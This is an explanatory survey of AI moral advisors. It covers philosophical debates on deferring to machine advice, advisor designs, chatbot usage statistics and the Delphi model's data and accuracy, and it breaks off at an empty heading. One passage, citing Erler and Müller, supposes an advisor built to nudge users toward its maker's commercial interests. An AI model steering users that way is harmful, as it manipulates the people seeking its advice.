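# AI moral advisors trained on ethics articles and human moral judgements: design, validation and trust

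## What an AI moral advisor is, and the case of a couple who consult one

An AI moral advisor is a computer system that tells a person what would be morally right or best to do in their situation. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed such systems since the 1990s, mostly as proposals. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now give moral advice to anyone who asks for it, so the discussion also covers existing software. Two recurring questions are whether anyone should build an advisor for this purpose and whether people who consult one should follow its advice.

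In *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, published by Media Evolution in August 2022, the ethicist Nikolaj Møller imagines a couple in London in 2027 who consult an AI moral advisor. Ann and Greg, in their early thirties, very much want a family, but they worry about the state of the planet and believe a child of theirs would add to the damage. They are considering adoption or having no children when Ann remembers an app a friend mentioned. Its algorithm was trained on a large database of ethics articles and people's moral judgements about what to do in various situations. The couple enter their circumstances and moral commitments and ask whether to have a child, adopt one or remain childless. Much as an ethics panel might, the app gives them a recommendation, which is to remain childless despite their hopes for a family.

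That short answer doesn't show the choices the app's makers made before Ann and Greg opened it. They chose the data, and the mix of articles and opinions could decide the matter by itself. A philosopher who writes about climate and procreation may argue that even a first child is hard to justify, while a survey of ordinary people would probably find few who agree. The makers also chose an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many conflicting views into one recommendation. A rule that follows the most common view and one that gives extra weight to whichever wrong would be gravest can produce opposite recommendations from the same material.

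The makers also had to decide how much the couple's own outlook, both their concern for the environment and their longing for a child, could influence the answer. They had to decide how much of the reasoning to show, and in Møller's story the couple get only a clear-cut answer. They also had to decide what tests the app must pass before release. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu propose testing four things in a model that people consult on moral dilemmas: whether it can argue credibly for a solution, whether it detects moral issues, whether its choices match its stated values, and whether it is open about the values that guide it. An app could do well on the first test and badly on the rest without Ann and Greg being able to tell.

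### Judgements, verdicts and advice

A moral judgement is a person's opinion that an action is right, wrong, permissible or required. Moral judgement data are records of these opinions, which developers use to train or test a model. A verdict is the advisor's answer, apart from any reasons it gives. Advice is a recommendation to someone who has to act and who remains free to ignore it. Møller insists on that freedom and holds that people are responsible for what they do, even if an app recommended it.

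Advice also differs from a nudge, which steers people by changing how a choice looks to them instead of giving them reasons. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) discusses a suggestion by the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin for companion robots that would use incentives to foster attitudes in line with John Rawls's principles of justice. Such a robot might well improve its owner's conduct without giving advice.

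The app's verdict could mean two things. It could mean that having a child would be wrong for Ann and Greg whatever they care about, or that remaining childless would best serve their commitment to limiting environmental damage. The second claim is much easier to defend because it depends largely on facts about consumption and emissions. Møller bases the case for following the app on this second claim, arguing that doing so can be reasonable if the app judges better than the couple how to live up to a commitment they sincerely hold. But Ann and Greg also want a family, which conflicts with that commitment, and facts about emissions can't settle how much a family should count.

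The data add a further ambiguity, between descriptive and normative claims. "Most people think a couple may have a child if they want one" is a claim about what people think, whereas "A couple may have a child if they want one" is a claim about what is right. A good survey can establish the first without settling the second, since most people may be mistaken. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) points to nineteenth-century views about slavery and the role of women, which were once widespread and are now discredited. A system that perfectly predicted the opinions of that time would have given terrible advice on both subjects.

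Describing people's moral judgements may not yield a single answer either. Lara and Deckers cite MIT's Moral Machine project, which asked over two million people from more than two hundred countries about dilemmas a driverless car might face and found that judgements varied significantly between cultural traditions. An advisor trained on records of such judgements (the research prototype Delphi learned from 1.7 million) learns to predict what people would say. People's opinions may still be good evidence of what is right, much as witnesses' reports are evidence of what happened. But the makers owe their users an argument for taking the step from "people would call this wrong" to "you ought not to do it".

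### How a model learns from articles and opinions

An app like Ann and Greg's would most likely use a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, define it as a model trained on large bodies of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In this first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts how a passage continues, and the training procedure slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve later predictions. The text can include both ethics articles and quarrels on internet forums, and the model is trained to predict it whether or not what it states is true. The next stage is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a moral advisor, these might be descriptions of situations, each paired with what people judged to be right,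 and the training adjusts the same internal numbers until the model's answers resemble the examples. A developer can also supply the finished model with documents. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant texts, say six articles on the ethics of having children, and gives them to the model along with the question. This method doesn't change the internal numbers.

If the model consulted six articles to answer Ann and Greg, the app can list them, and the couple can read them and see whether they agree. If the articles were instead part of its training data, their influence is mixed with that of everything else the model was trained on, and even its makers would struggle to say which articles determined the answer.

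### Three designs

Ann and Greg wanted to be told what to do, but an advisor can work in other ways. Lara and Deckers sort the proposals into three groups. An "exhaustive" advisor issues verdicts, an "auxiliary" one applies the user's own values, and a "Socratic" one only asks questions.

The idea of an advisor that issues verdicts goes back to 1995, when the computer scientist James Gips suggested that machines might reason about morality better than people because they are tireless, impartial and consistent, and that their conclusions could guide human decisions. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) discuss this alongside the philosopher Eric Dietrich's far more radical argument from 2001 that morally superior machines should eventually replace humanity.

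Lara and Deckers object to a system that forces people to follow it, through a brain implant or penalties for disobedience. They argue that people do not agree on which moral theory to build in, that designers make mistakes, that no computer is a moral agent, that a fixed system would stifle moral progress, and that people who merely obey lose the capacity to judge for themselves. Ann and Greg can delete their app, so the worry about lost liberty is much weaker in their case, although they could still fall into the habit of not thinking. The objection about disagreement over moral theories applies fully to their app.

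Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed the second design in 2015, in which the user ranks a list of values and the system recommends whatever fits the ranking. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, developed it using the "ideal observer", an imagined judge with complete information and no bias. Their advisor tells users what they ought to do "if *these* are your principles". Their examples are mostly everyday ones, such as which bin to use for an empty cup or which eggs to buy. The design suits these cases well, because a shopper who cares about hens lacks only the facts about the farm. The couple, however, have most of the facts they can use but no settled ranking. For people without a worked-out moral theory, Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the system could ask what they think is appropriate in different circumstances and derive a set of rules from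 the answers. Lara and Deckers object that the user remains too passive and that the design does nothing to encourage users to question the values they started with.

Their own proposal is the Socratic one, in which the user offers a first answer and the system tests it. The system checks the factual claims, asks what the key words mean, looks for faults in the logic and points out what the main ethical theories would imply. The user makes the final judgement. Lara later named this assistant SocrAI and argued that it could be neutral about values because it would hold people only to standards of good reasoning. It might ask Ann and Greg what evidence they have about a child's environmental impact, whether they mean the child's own consumption or that of all later descendants, and whether they would think badly of friends who had a baby.

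Socratic questioning would probably help the couple more than a bare verdict. But Lara admits that many users will not enjoy having their beliefs challenged, and that only those who already value self-examination are likely to persist. A couple who need to decide this year may also come away with better questions but no decision. The claim that the method is neutral is weaker than it looks, too. Landes and colleagues, who favour the Socratic design, point out that a question can imply a verdict, as when a machine asks a diner "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" An app that asked Ann and Greg whether they were sure about bringing a child into a warming world would likewise imply that they shouldn't.

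A real system can combine these designs. Møller's app combines the first two by using both the couple's commitments and outside opinion, though he does not specify in what proportion. A general chatbot, which people already consult for moral advice, can do all three, depending on how its developer fine-tuned it and what the user types. Much recent writing agrees with Lara and Deckers. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) reports the view of several scholars that advisors should encourage reflection and not act as arbiters.

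### Who already asks

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice, 82% had used it to look up information, and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 404 Media, November 2026). Adults also use AI for personal matters. In a 2025 survey of about 1,058 people across 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 42.8% used AI at least once a week for emotional support or personal issues. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have turned to chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes.

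These figures cover advice in general, most of which is not moral advice. Moral advice concerns what would be right, which usually includes what one owes to other people, whereas someone who asks how to sleep better wants to know what works. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 19% of American adolescents and young adults in a November 2025 survey by the research institute RAND had asked chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from about 13% early that year. The increase was in requests for comfort and help with coping, not specifically for moral advice.

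Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* gives slightly more relevant figures, broken down by subject, for Americans who use chatbots in this personal way, surveyed in May 2026. Of these, 67% had sought help with health and lifestyle, 41% with finances, 39% with career or education and 31% with family issues, and 26% had explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. That last group is roughly 7% of all internet-using American adults, though exploring one's beliefs is not quite the same as asking what to do.

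The best evidence about what people type to a chatbot comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company drew a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier then picked out about 38,000 (6%) in which people asked what they themselves should do, typically in the form "Should I…?". (Anthropic's 2025 figure of 2.9%, summarised in *Claude for Affective Use*, covers conversations driven by emotional or psychological needs, so the difference does not mean that requests for guidance doubled.) Health made up 27% of the 2026 requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Ethics was one of five smaller categories that made up most of the rest.

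The share of Claude conversations that involve moral advice is probably well above the share filed under ethics, though nobody has measured it. Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and people seldom label their questions as moral. Whether to accept a job abroad may look like a career question, but it is also a moral one if the applicant's mother is ill and has nobody else. Ann and Greg's question would probably have gone under parenting or relationships. Oliver and colleagues argue that relationship dilemmas and parenting worries call for recommendations about how people ought to behave, so a chatbot that answers them can function as a moral adviser even if nobody designed it as one.

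The transcripts also don't show what people did next. In 22% of cases, people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources, but Anthropic could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. Møller doubted that people would ever be comfortable letting an app decide something as important as whether to have a child, even when following its advice would be reasonable.

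## When it is reasonable to follow someone else's moral advice

Most people who believe that matter has more than four phases have never checked. They believe it because a physicist who seemed to know told them, and that is reason enough. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) contrasts this with a person who believes that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. Philosophers generally find relying on others this way odd, as do participants in experiments, and it seems odd even if the professor is right.

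Moral deference is accepting a moral claim because someone else makes it, without grasping the reasons for it. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) uses the term "pure moral testimony" for a moral claim passed on without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". Hills notes that nobody objects to trusting a friend on whether animals can suffer, or to hearing the friend's arguments and assessing them. Deference is partial when someone changes their mind partly because of the reasons and partly because they trust the person who gave them.

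Ann and Greg's app gives no reasons, so if they follow it they defer to it completely. Its verdict depends on how much damage having a child would do and how much that damage should count against their wish for a family, so they would be deferring on both. It is ordinary to rely on an expert for the first judgement, but not for the second.

*Artificial moral experts* (Rodríguez-López and Rueda, 2023) adopts a definition of a moral expert as someone who knows what people ought to do, or who can at least help them see what good moral reasons they have. The philosopher Julia Driver distinguishes people who judge well, act well and analyse morality well. An ethics professor may be good only at analysis. Moral authority is the standing that leads others to give weight to what a person says on a moral question, and it need not come from study. A hospice nurse who has never read an ethics journal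 may have a great deal of moral authority on the subject of dying.

### Sparrow's argument against moral machines

In Sparrow (2021), *Why machines cannot be moral*, Adam has to decide whether doctors should keep treating his father Zack, who is in a coma after a car accident. If they stop, Zack will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam loves his father and cannot decide. He installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its suggestion and sleeps well that night.

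Sparrow thinks Adam is a fool to follow an app's moral advice. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a recommended garage diagnose his car. Nobody would call Brian's or Charles's thinking shallow. If the garage gets it wrong, Charles can tell himself that he did the sensible thing, whereas any remorse Adam feels will be about his own decision, not the app's. Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a sum or a faulty engine does not.

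Møller's essay for Media Evolution turns this into an argument that can be set out in four premises:

1. People should follow moral advice only from a moral authority.
2. To establish that someone is a moral authority, one has to establish that they are wise, compassionate and trustworthy.
3. Judging whether someone has these qualities requires body language, facial expression and tone of voice.
4. Machines have no body language, facial expression or tone of voice.

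If all four are true, nobody should follow a machine's moral advice.

Sparrow allows that anyone, or any book, can usefully explain what expected utility is, and that doctors can tell Adam how many people his father's organs would save. He never says that only an authority's advice is worth having, but moral authority affects how much weight advice carries beyond such information. He thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar dilemma. Even then, the decision stays with the person who asked. Sparrow would object to following even a wise friend's advice if "following" it meant acting on a verdict without further thought.

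Møller's version also leaves out an important part of Sparrow's argument. Sparrow grounds moral authority in a person's life history and character as well as in how they come across. He argues that machines lack both the kind of life that could show they understand what is at stake and expressive bodies and faces. Møller's premises include only the point about bodies and faces, which is much easier to argue against.

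### Møller's counterexamples

Against Sparrow's premise about bodies, Møller points out that readers often judge an author wise or compassionate from the page alone, and that people might seek advice from a paralysed army veteran who speaks through a synthetic voice. Both examples refute the premise as Sparrow words it. Sparrow could weaken it to the claim that readers recognise wisdom in print only because they have first met it in people. That may be true, but it wouldn't stop anyone from recognising good advice on a screen. The veteran example also partly weakens Møller's own case, since people would want the veteran's advice because of his life experience, which the app lacks.

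Sparrow also claims that wise machines cannot distinguish themselves from foolish ones, so neither word applies to them. Chatbot users can now tell a thoughtful answer from a glib one, but it is harder to infer anything about the system from this, because the same model will write gravely or flippantly on request. Chatbots also speak aloud expressively, so the premise that machines have no tone of voice is out of date. But a warm voice is still output, and Sparrow's deeper worry is that no amount of output can settle whether it reflects anything inside the machine.

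Møller gives a counterexample to the premise about wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness. Someone asks a trusted friend for advice, and the friend asks a third person, then passes on the answer with an assurance that this person is worth listening to. The one who asked never assessed the adviser's wisdom. This shows that the person taking advice need not assess the adviser, but somebody still has to, because a friend's assurance, like a glowing review of a moral app, is only as good as the grounds for it.

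Møller uses the example of Henry to argue that a moral adviser does not need authority. Henry has lived by Christian values for years and is an excellent judge of Christian morality. He is very shy, stutters and prefers to advise only his close circle, who mostly do as he suggests. Møller says that Henry lacks authority and that people are right to follow him anyway. But Henry looks very much like an authority in Sparrow's sense, at least to those who know him, because he has lived by the values he gives advice on and takes moral questions seriously. He lacks only a public manner, and it is hard to see why Sparrow would require one.

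*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) gives a better counterexample by rewriting Adam's story. Adam is running out of time, cannot decide and considers tossing a coin. He knew his father better than anyone did, so he asks himself who knows *him* best. The answer is Hal, an AI that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. He consults Hal and accepts that the responsibility remains his. This Adam does not seem shallow, although Hal has no life history and no moral authority. The example has limited reach, because Hal only works out what fits Adam's values and his father's, and because almost any sensible procedure is better than tossing a coin. But it shows that following advice from something without authority can sometimes be reasonable.

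### Standing behind one's words

Even without the premise about bodies, Sparrow can still use the philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea that some people "stand behind" their words. They speak fully aware of how serious the question is and that others may hold them responsible for what they say, and the lives they have led give their words weight. Suppose a friend of Ann and Greg chose not to have children and tells them what that has been like at fifty. She stands behind her words, and could do so even in a letter. The app can't, because it has never had to make such a choice and will feel no remorse if the couple regret theirs in twenty years. Its makers might have to answer for its advice in court, but they don't know Ann and Greg.

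The idea therefore does not depend on the premise about bodies, but it is less clear what it proves. Experience and accountability may matter as evidence of good judgement, since people who have been through something, and who will have to answer for what they say, tend to advise with more care. If so, other evidence of good judgement could serve instead. Sparrow rules this out by denying that anyone can calculate a moral adviser's reliability in the way one might calculate a garage's.

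That denial fits poorly with the rest of his view. He holds that moral questions have right and wrong answers, which nobody can change just by approving of their own choice, and he grants that some people may be more ethical than others. If there are right answers, some advisers will reach them more often than others, even if nobody can measure how often. He can still fairly say that advisers' accuracy is very hard to measure, which is as true of humans as of machines.

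Sparrow also replies that shallow or sentimental thinking is itself a way of being wrong about a moral question, so Adam goes wrong even if the app picks the better option. This seems a fair criticism of Adam, who hardly thinks at all, but it is a criticism of how he used the app. It would not apply to someone who had thought hard for weeks before consulting the app.

### Better judgement instead of authority

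Møller argues that it is reasonable to follow someone's moral advice because they have better judgement on the matter in question, not because they have authority. He treats much of moral judgement as skill in applying words such as "bullying", "lie" and "coward". An oversensitive person sees lies in trivial inaccuracies, while members of a minority may be better than others at spotting racist remarks. His main example is an employee who suspects that a colleague is being harassed but is also that colleague's friend. The employee might sensibly ask an outsider who has seen harassment before, and act on the answer.

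Since anyone can claim to be a good judge, Møller proposes two credentials. One is relevant moral experience, gained by acting, seeing the consequences and learning from them. The other is being in a good position to judge, meaning free from morally irrelevant influences, such as racial bias, that distort judgement. In 2022 he knew of no AI application that had these credentials or judged better than an average adult.

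A language model has no moral experience of its own, but it has learned from a vast number of reports by people who do. No human adviser has heard from so many parents and childless couples. Those reports are a skewed sample, though, because people write about decisions they regret or feel a need to defend, and few report how things turned out thirty years later. An app would also seldom learn what became of the couples it advised, so it could not correct itself as Møller's experienced judge does. Its makers could follow up with users and train the model on the results, which would bring it closer to having the credential.

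Some philosophers think reports could never be enough. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that first-person experience is important for moral understanding. Lara and Deckers argue that computers lack the emotional sensitivity that moral judgement needs. In their example, Geoff, who likes eating mussels, finds some unfamiliar mussel-like animals on a beach. As he is about to boil them, they say "cook me". Geoff might be moved to spare them, but Lara and Deckers expected in 2019 that a computer would follow parameters fixed in advance and advise treating them as mussels. The example is now dated, because a current chatbot would almost certainly remark on talking shellfish. It still wouldn't be moved by them as Geoff might be, and whether good advice requires that is disputed.

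An AI advisor seems easier to keep free of distortion than a human one because it has no personal stake in the decision, such as a longing for a child or a mother who hopes for grandchildren. But it can pick up prejudices from its training text, and its makers' interests can also distort its advice. Erler and Müller (2025) warn in *AI as IA* that a company could program an advisor to nudge users towards whatever benefits the company or its business partners. For example, an advisor whose maker earned commission from fertility clinics would be a poor source of advice for Ann and Greg.

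Bias is easier to test for in machines than in people. For people, Møller suggests frank conversations with friends, or tests such as Project Implicit, which looks for implicit associations related to race and age. A tester can ask a model the couple's question a thousand times, changing only their race or income, which would be impractical with a human adviser. Testers could therefore establish this credential for a model one bias at a time, but only for the biases they think to look for.

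### Understanding, and when it can wait

Hills's objection to deference applies even if the adviser is always right. Someone who defers may come to know a moral truth without understanding why it is true, and Hills describes this understanding as a set of abilities. People who understand why a moral claim is true can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can infer the claim from the reason it is true, and give that reason when presented with the claim. They can also do both for similar claims and reasons that they have not met before.

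If the app tells Ann and Greg to remain childless and they simply believe it, they have only its conclusion. They couldn't say whether the answer would change if they gave up flying and moved to a small flat, or whether Greg's sister was wrong to have twins.

Hills also thinks that an action done out of deference lacks moral worth, because moral worth comes from doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right does nothing wrong, but he is not responding to the customer's claim to fair treatment.

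In reply, *testimony and moral understanding (2013)* grants that testimony yields knowledge at best, and that understanding matters in ways that mere knowledge does not. Relying on testimony may therefore be less than ideal, but it does not follow that doing so is bad, or that people would understand more if they ignored a reliable source.

Hills largely agrees. She observes that a virtuous person would drink one glass of wine, but people who know they will not stop at one should not try to do the same. In the same way, some people should practise moral judgement, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. The philosopher Karen Jones describes one such person, Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and racism but is poor at recognising all but blatant cases. When women he knew called certain men sexist, he often could not see why. Jones thinks he should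 have taken their word for it, and Hills accepts that people with good reason to distrust their own judgement may defer to others.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda add urgent cases, in which there is no time to consider the reasons. They argue that doing the right thing also matters, and that caring only about one's own moral understanding is as much a fault as not caring about it at all. This seems right when other people would be harmed. For example, the women in Peter's life would have gained little if he had spent several years working it out for himself.

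The philosopher Paulina Sliwa goes further and argues that there is nothing wrong with moral deference. According to Hills, Sliwa points out that some of the examples that make it look bad involve people who don't know, say, that killing the innocent is wrong, and that their ignorance is what troubles us. Such ignorance doesn't explain every case. Sliwa also discusses Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat and has recently realised that eating it raises moral issues, but doesn't think further about them. Eleanor isn't morally ignorant, so if she then takes a friend's word on the question, the problem seems to be that she could have thought about it and didn't bother.

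Peter is different because he cares about the question, knows what he is bad at and has found people who are better at it. Ann and Greg might suspect their own judgement because they want a family so much, although their guilt about the planet could equally bias them the other way. But they don't have Peter's evidence that the adviser judges better than they do. When the women explained a case to him, he could sometimes see that they were right, and an app that gives only a verdict provides no similar evidence.

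### Checking an adviser's track record

The philosopher Sarah McGrath objects to deferring to supposed moral experts because there is no independent way to check their verdicts. Someone who knows no meteorology can check a weather forecaster by waiting until tomorrow. But to check a moral expert, people have to make moral judgements of their own, and if they trusted those they would hardly need the expert.

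Hills replies that doubts about the reliability of moral judgement apply as much to one's own judgement as to anyone else's, so they give no reason to prefer working things out alone. An adviser needs only enough experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand, not about everything.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda think that people can check more than the objection allows. In their example, a man reacts on the spur of the moment in ways he later thinks wrong, but after a couple of days he comes to endorse his friend's answers. The friend therefore has a track record that the man can assess with his own calmer judgement. This kind of check catches errors of haste and temper but misses any error that the two of them share, such as a common prejudice.

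Another proposal in the same paper is to look at how people who followed an expert's advice are doing, including whether their moral lives have improved. Judging moral improvement raises McGrath's problem again, but some of the relevant evidence is factual. For example, Ann and Greg would want to know if most couples whom an app had told to remain childless were bitterly unhappy ten years later.

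Users can also test the app on questions whose answers they are sure of. If it rates abandoning a dog on a motorway as acceptable, they should not rely on it. This test rules out terrible advisors, but it shows much less about how well the app handles hard questions, because a model can get the easy ones right by repeating what nearly everyone says.

Erler and Müller suggest that somebody else could do the checking, through an optional certificate like those for human advisers. Norway's financial sector, they note, has begun to certify automated advisers. They see no insurmountable obstacle to certifying moral advisors, because standardised tests of critical thinking and university courses in ethics already exist. But financial advice, unlike moral advice, produces results that clients can check in their accounts. A critical-thinking test also measures only how well someone reasons, and people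 can reason well from appalling premises. A certificate could therefore help rule out sloppy or self-serving advice, but the couple still couldn't learn from it whether the app gives the right weight to a family.

### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that people who hand moral decisions to technology may lose the skill of making them, which she calls moral deskilling. In this view, people develop moral skill through repeated practice in suitable conditions and get worse when they stop practising. In their authority-machine paper, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare this with satellite navigation, whose habitual use harms people's spatial memory. A driver who can no longer read a map has lost only a useful skill and may have gained something more useful. Vallor thinks moral skills are different because they lead to a virtuous character. She thinks people who could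 not act justly or compassionately without a machine's help would be diminished.

Rodríguez-López and Rueda reply that no data support the fear of dependence and that people may learn from the experts they consult. They dismiss the worry too quickly, since a lack of studies is not evidence of safety. But people do learn from machines. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai mention research which found that professional Go players improved after observing how AI programs play. Knowing who won helps Go players learn, but a person who takes moral advice often gets no such feedback.

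Liu, Moore and colleagues, including Vallor, accept in *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022) that an advisor could cause deskilling if it made practice in moral judgement unnecessary. They add that people may not accept the advice passively. They may take it only when it matches what they already wanted, ignore it or seek a second opinion. How much skill they lose probably depends on how often they ask. Ann and Greg had been debating their options for some time before they opened the app, so they lose little practice by consulting it once, much less than someone who asks a chatbot every evening how to answer a difficult parent.

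In a related objection, Iskra Fileva argues that everyone has a duty to exercise their own moral reasoning, because a community works out its morality together and people who merely defer are free-riding on the rest. They are also less likely to notice when a priest, a parent or a philosopher is wrong. This objection is stronger against a widely used advisor than against a wise aunt, because a popular app could give the same bad advice to millions of people who have stopped checking, while a mistaken aunt misleads only one family.

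### Advisors that leave the verdict to the user

Lara and Deckers designed their Socratic assistant to address worries like these. It would ask questions, warn users about conditions that impair deliberation, such as lack of sleep or food, and advise them on how to carry out their decisions. Lara and Deckers judge a design partly by what would happen if the machine stopped working. Users of an advisor that only recommends actions might then decide little better than they did before using it, while users of a Socratic assistant should have learned something about moral reasoning.

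One of the older programs they build on shows how this might work. It presented the real case of Dax Cowart, who was terribly burned and insisted on his right to stop the treatment imposed on him. Users watched interviews with Cowart and with his doctor, lawyer and mother. From time to time the program asked them whether his request to die should be accepted, then offered further information and perspectives that might change their minds.

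Landes, Voinea and Uszkai explain why this approach might avoid the objections to deference. If Rahij notices that it is raining, he can tell Sonja, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. If she looks, her belief no longer depends on his reliability. They call an advisor that tells people what is right an authority machine, and one that gets them to see it for themselves an inspiration machine. By the same logic, people can learn from a chatbot that has no moral authority, experience or track record, provided they assess what it produces. Sparrow could accept most of this, since he allows that a machine can offer ethical advice in the way a book can.

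The approach still requires some trust. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja should check her statistics, and she laughs it off. When Billy, who has extensive training in statistics, raises the same question, she has good reason to check them. Likewise, people need to find an inspiration machine credible enough to take its questions seriously, but not so credible that they treat those questions as hidden instructions.

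Landes, Voinea and Uszkai acknowledge that what people can learn by inspiration is limited by their own patience, knowledge and abilities. Peter is a hard case for them, because he could not see the sexism even when others pointed it out, and he needed someone to tell him. Adam may have no time for a dialogue, because the doctors are waiting. Rodríguez-López and Rueda count the Socratic assistant as a moral expert and praise it for never saying "you should do X". But they also argue that deferring to an expert is sometimes wise, and in those cases their preferred assistant would not give the advice they think people are entitled to follow.

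Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) withhold the verdict in a different way in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* Their prototype, CONSIDER, uses a language model to present the user with an opposing view on subjects that people avoid discussing because disagreement is so bitter. They follow John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true, may be partly true or, even if wholly false, may help people understand their own position better. They count it a success if users become clearer about what they value, whether or not they change their minds. Ann and Greg have been making the environmental case to themselves for some time. They might get more from a good argument for having a child than from more questions about their carbon footprint, though they would still have to decide without a recommendation.

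An advisor could combine the approaches by asking questions first, then giving a verdict with reasons to users who still want one. That would help Peter and Adam, and it would give Ann and Greg something to argue with. But people may skip to the verdict, or read the reasons without weighing them. In experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett, an AI's moral advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none.

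## Learning from ordinary people's moral judgements

The app in Møller's story learned from ethics articles and from people's moral judgements. Delphi, a research prototype that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released in October 2021, shows what a system can learn from the judgements alone. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of it. A user types a short description of an act, and Delphi returns a short verdict without giving reasons. The verdict is "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

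### The data and the model

The team's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Nearly all come from four existing datasets collected from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay.

Social Chemistry is by far the largest of the four datasets. Its situations come from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb for these situations, each joining an action ("running the blender at 5am") to a judgement ("it's rude"). ETHICS contributes short scenarios that workers marked as right or wrong. Moral Stories contributes narratives in which a character pursues an aim in an acceptable or unacceptable way. Social Bias Frames contributes social media posts that workers checked for offensiveness.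 The team included it so that Delphi would learn to label prejudiced remarks as wrong.

The team used templates to turn this material into questions and answers. One rule of thumb, that it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend, became a statement with the answer "Yes, it's ok". A program also reversed the rule into a statement that turning down such trips is wrong, and paired it with "No, it's ok". Other entries describe an act or ask about it ("Can I change plans if there's a good reason?") and give a free-form answer. Some add a setting or a motive. In one series, a man hits heavy bags at a boxing gym, then does so after failing a test, and then to release his frustration. The team also varied grammar and punctuation so that "ate pizza" and "eating pizza" would get the same answer.

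Because of this rephrasing, the Norm Bank holds far fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions. *Can machines learn morality?* (2021), an earlier paper by the same team, reports that Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb supplied about 1.45 million entries, or roughly five each. Some hard questions are also missing. ETHICS deliberately leaves out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and would probably have left out Ann and Greg's question too.

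Delphi is built on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Researchers had already fine-tuned T5 on common-sense questions to create a model called Unicorn. Delphi's developers started from Unicorn because moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging whether it is all right to tell a child to touch a socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. The developers then fine-tuned Unicorn on the Norm Bank for about three days. The finished model gives each act one of three labels (good, discretionary, meaning up to the person, or bad) and a phrase such as "it's rude" or "you shouldn't".

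The model learned most of what it did from a small sample of the data. It reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on 0.1% of the examples, about 1,400 of them, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of them. Variety in the examples helped more than quantity. A mixture of simple acts ("speaking") and detailed ones ("speaking loudly in a library") gave better results than a set of simple acts seven times as large.

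### How closely Delphi matches the crowd

Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8% of the examples kept out of its training. The test was fairly forgiving. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's phrases was plausible, and the team took the majority view.

*Can machines learn morality?* also reports a stricter test, in which Delphi had to choose between good, discretionary and bad, and matched the annotators' label 80.4% of the time. If good and discretionary count as the same answer, about two thirds of the errors disappear and the score rises to 93.5%. The team merged the two labels because the boundary between them is often unclear. Eating apples, for instance, is good but has little moral weight. That seems fair for apples, but "having a child would be good" is very different advice from "having a child is up to you".

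The team also wrote 259 situations to test whether Delphi's verdicts changed sensibly when the details changed. For example, mowing the lawn late at night is rude, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere. Killing a bear is wrong, killing it to save a child is okay, and killing it to please a child is wrong. Delphi scored 88.7% on these situations. It agreed with human participants every time on the direction in which an added detail moved the verdict, and 74.5% of the time when the size of the change also counted. So Delphi does more than repeat stored phrases, although the people who built it also wrote this test.

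The comparisons with other models are now mainly of historical interest, because Jiang and colleagues tested nothing later than GPT-4. GPT-3, from 2020, scored 60.2% on the held-out examples without sample judgements and 82.8% after seeing 30 of them. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5% without samples. The team concludes that general training does not fully equip a model to predict people's moral judgements. But GPT-3 with samples did better than GPT-4 without them, which suggests that scores partly depend on knowing how these particular annotators sort and phrase their answers. The far more capable models that have since replaced GPT-4 would probably match the annotators' judgements more closely, at least after seeing some samples.

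### Whose judgements they are

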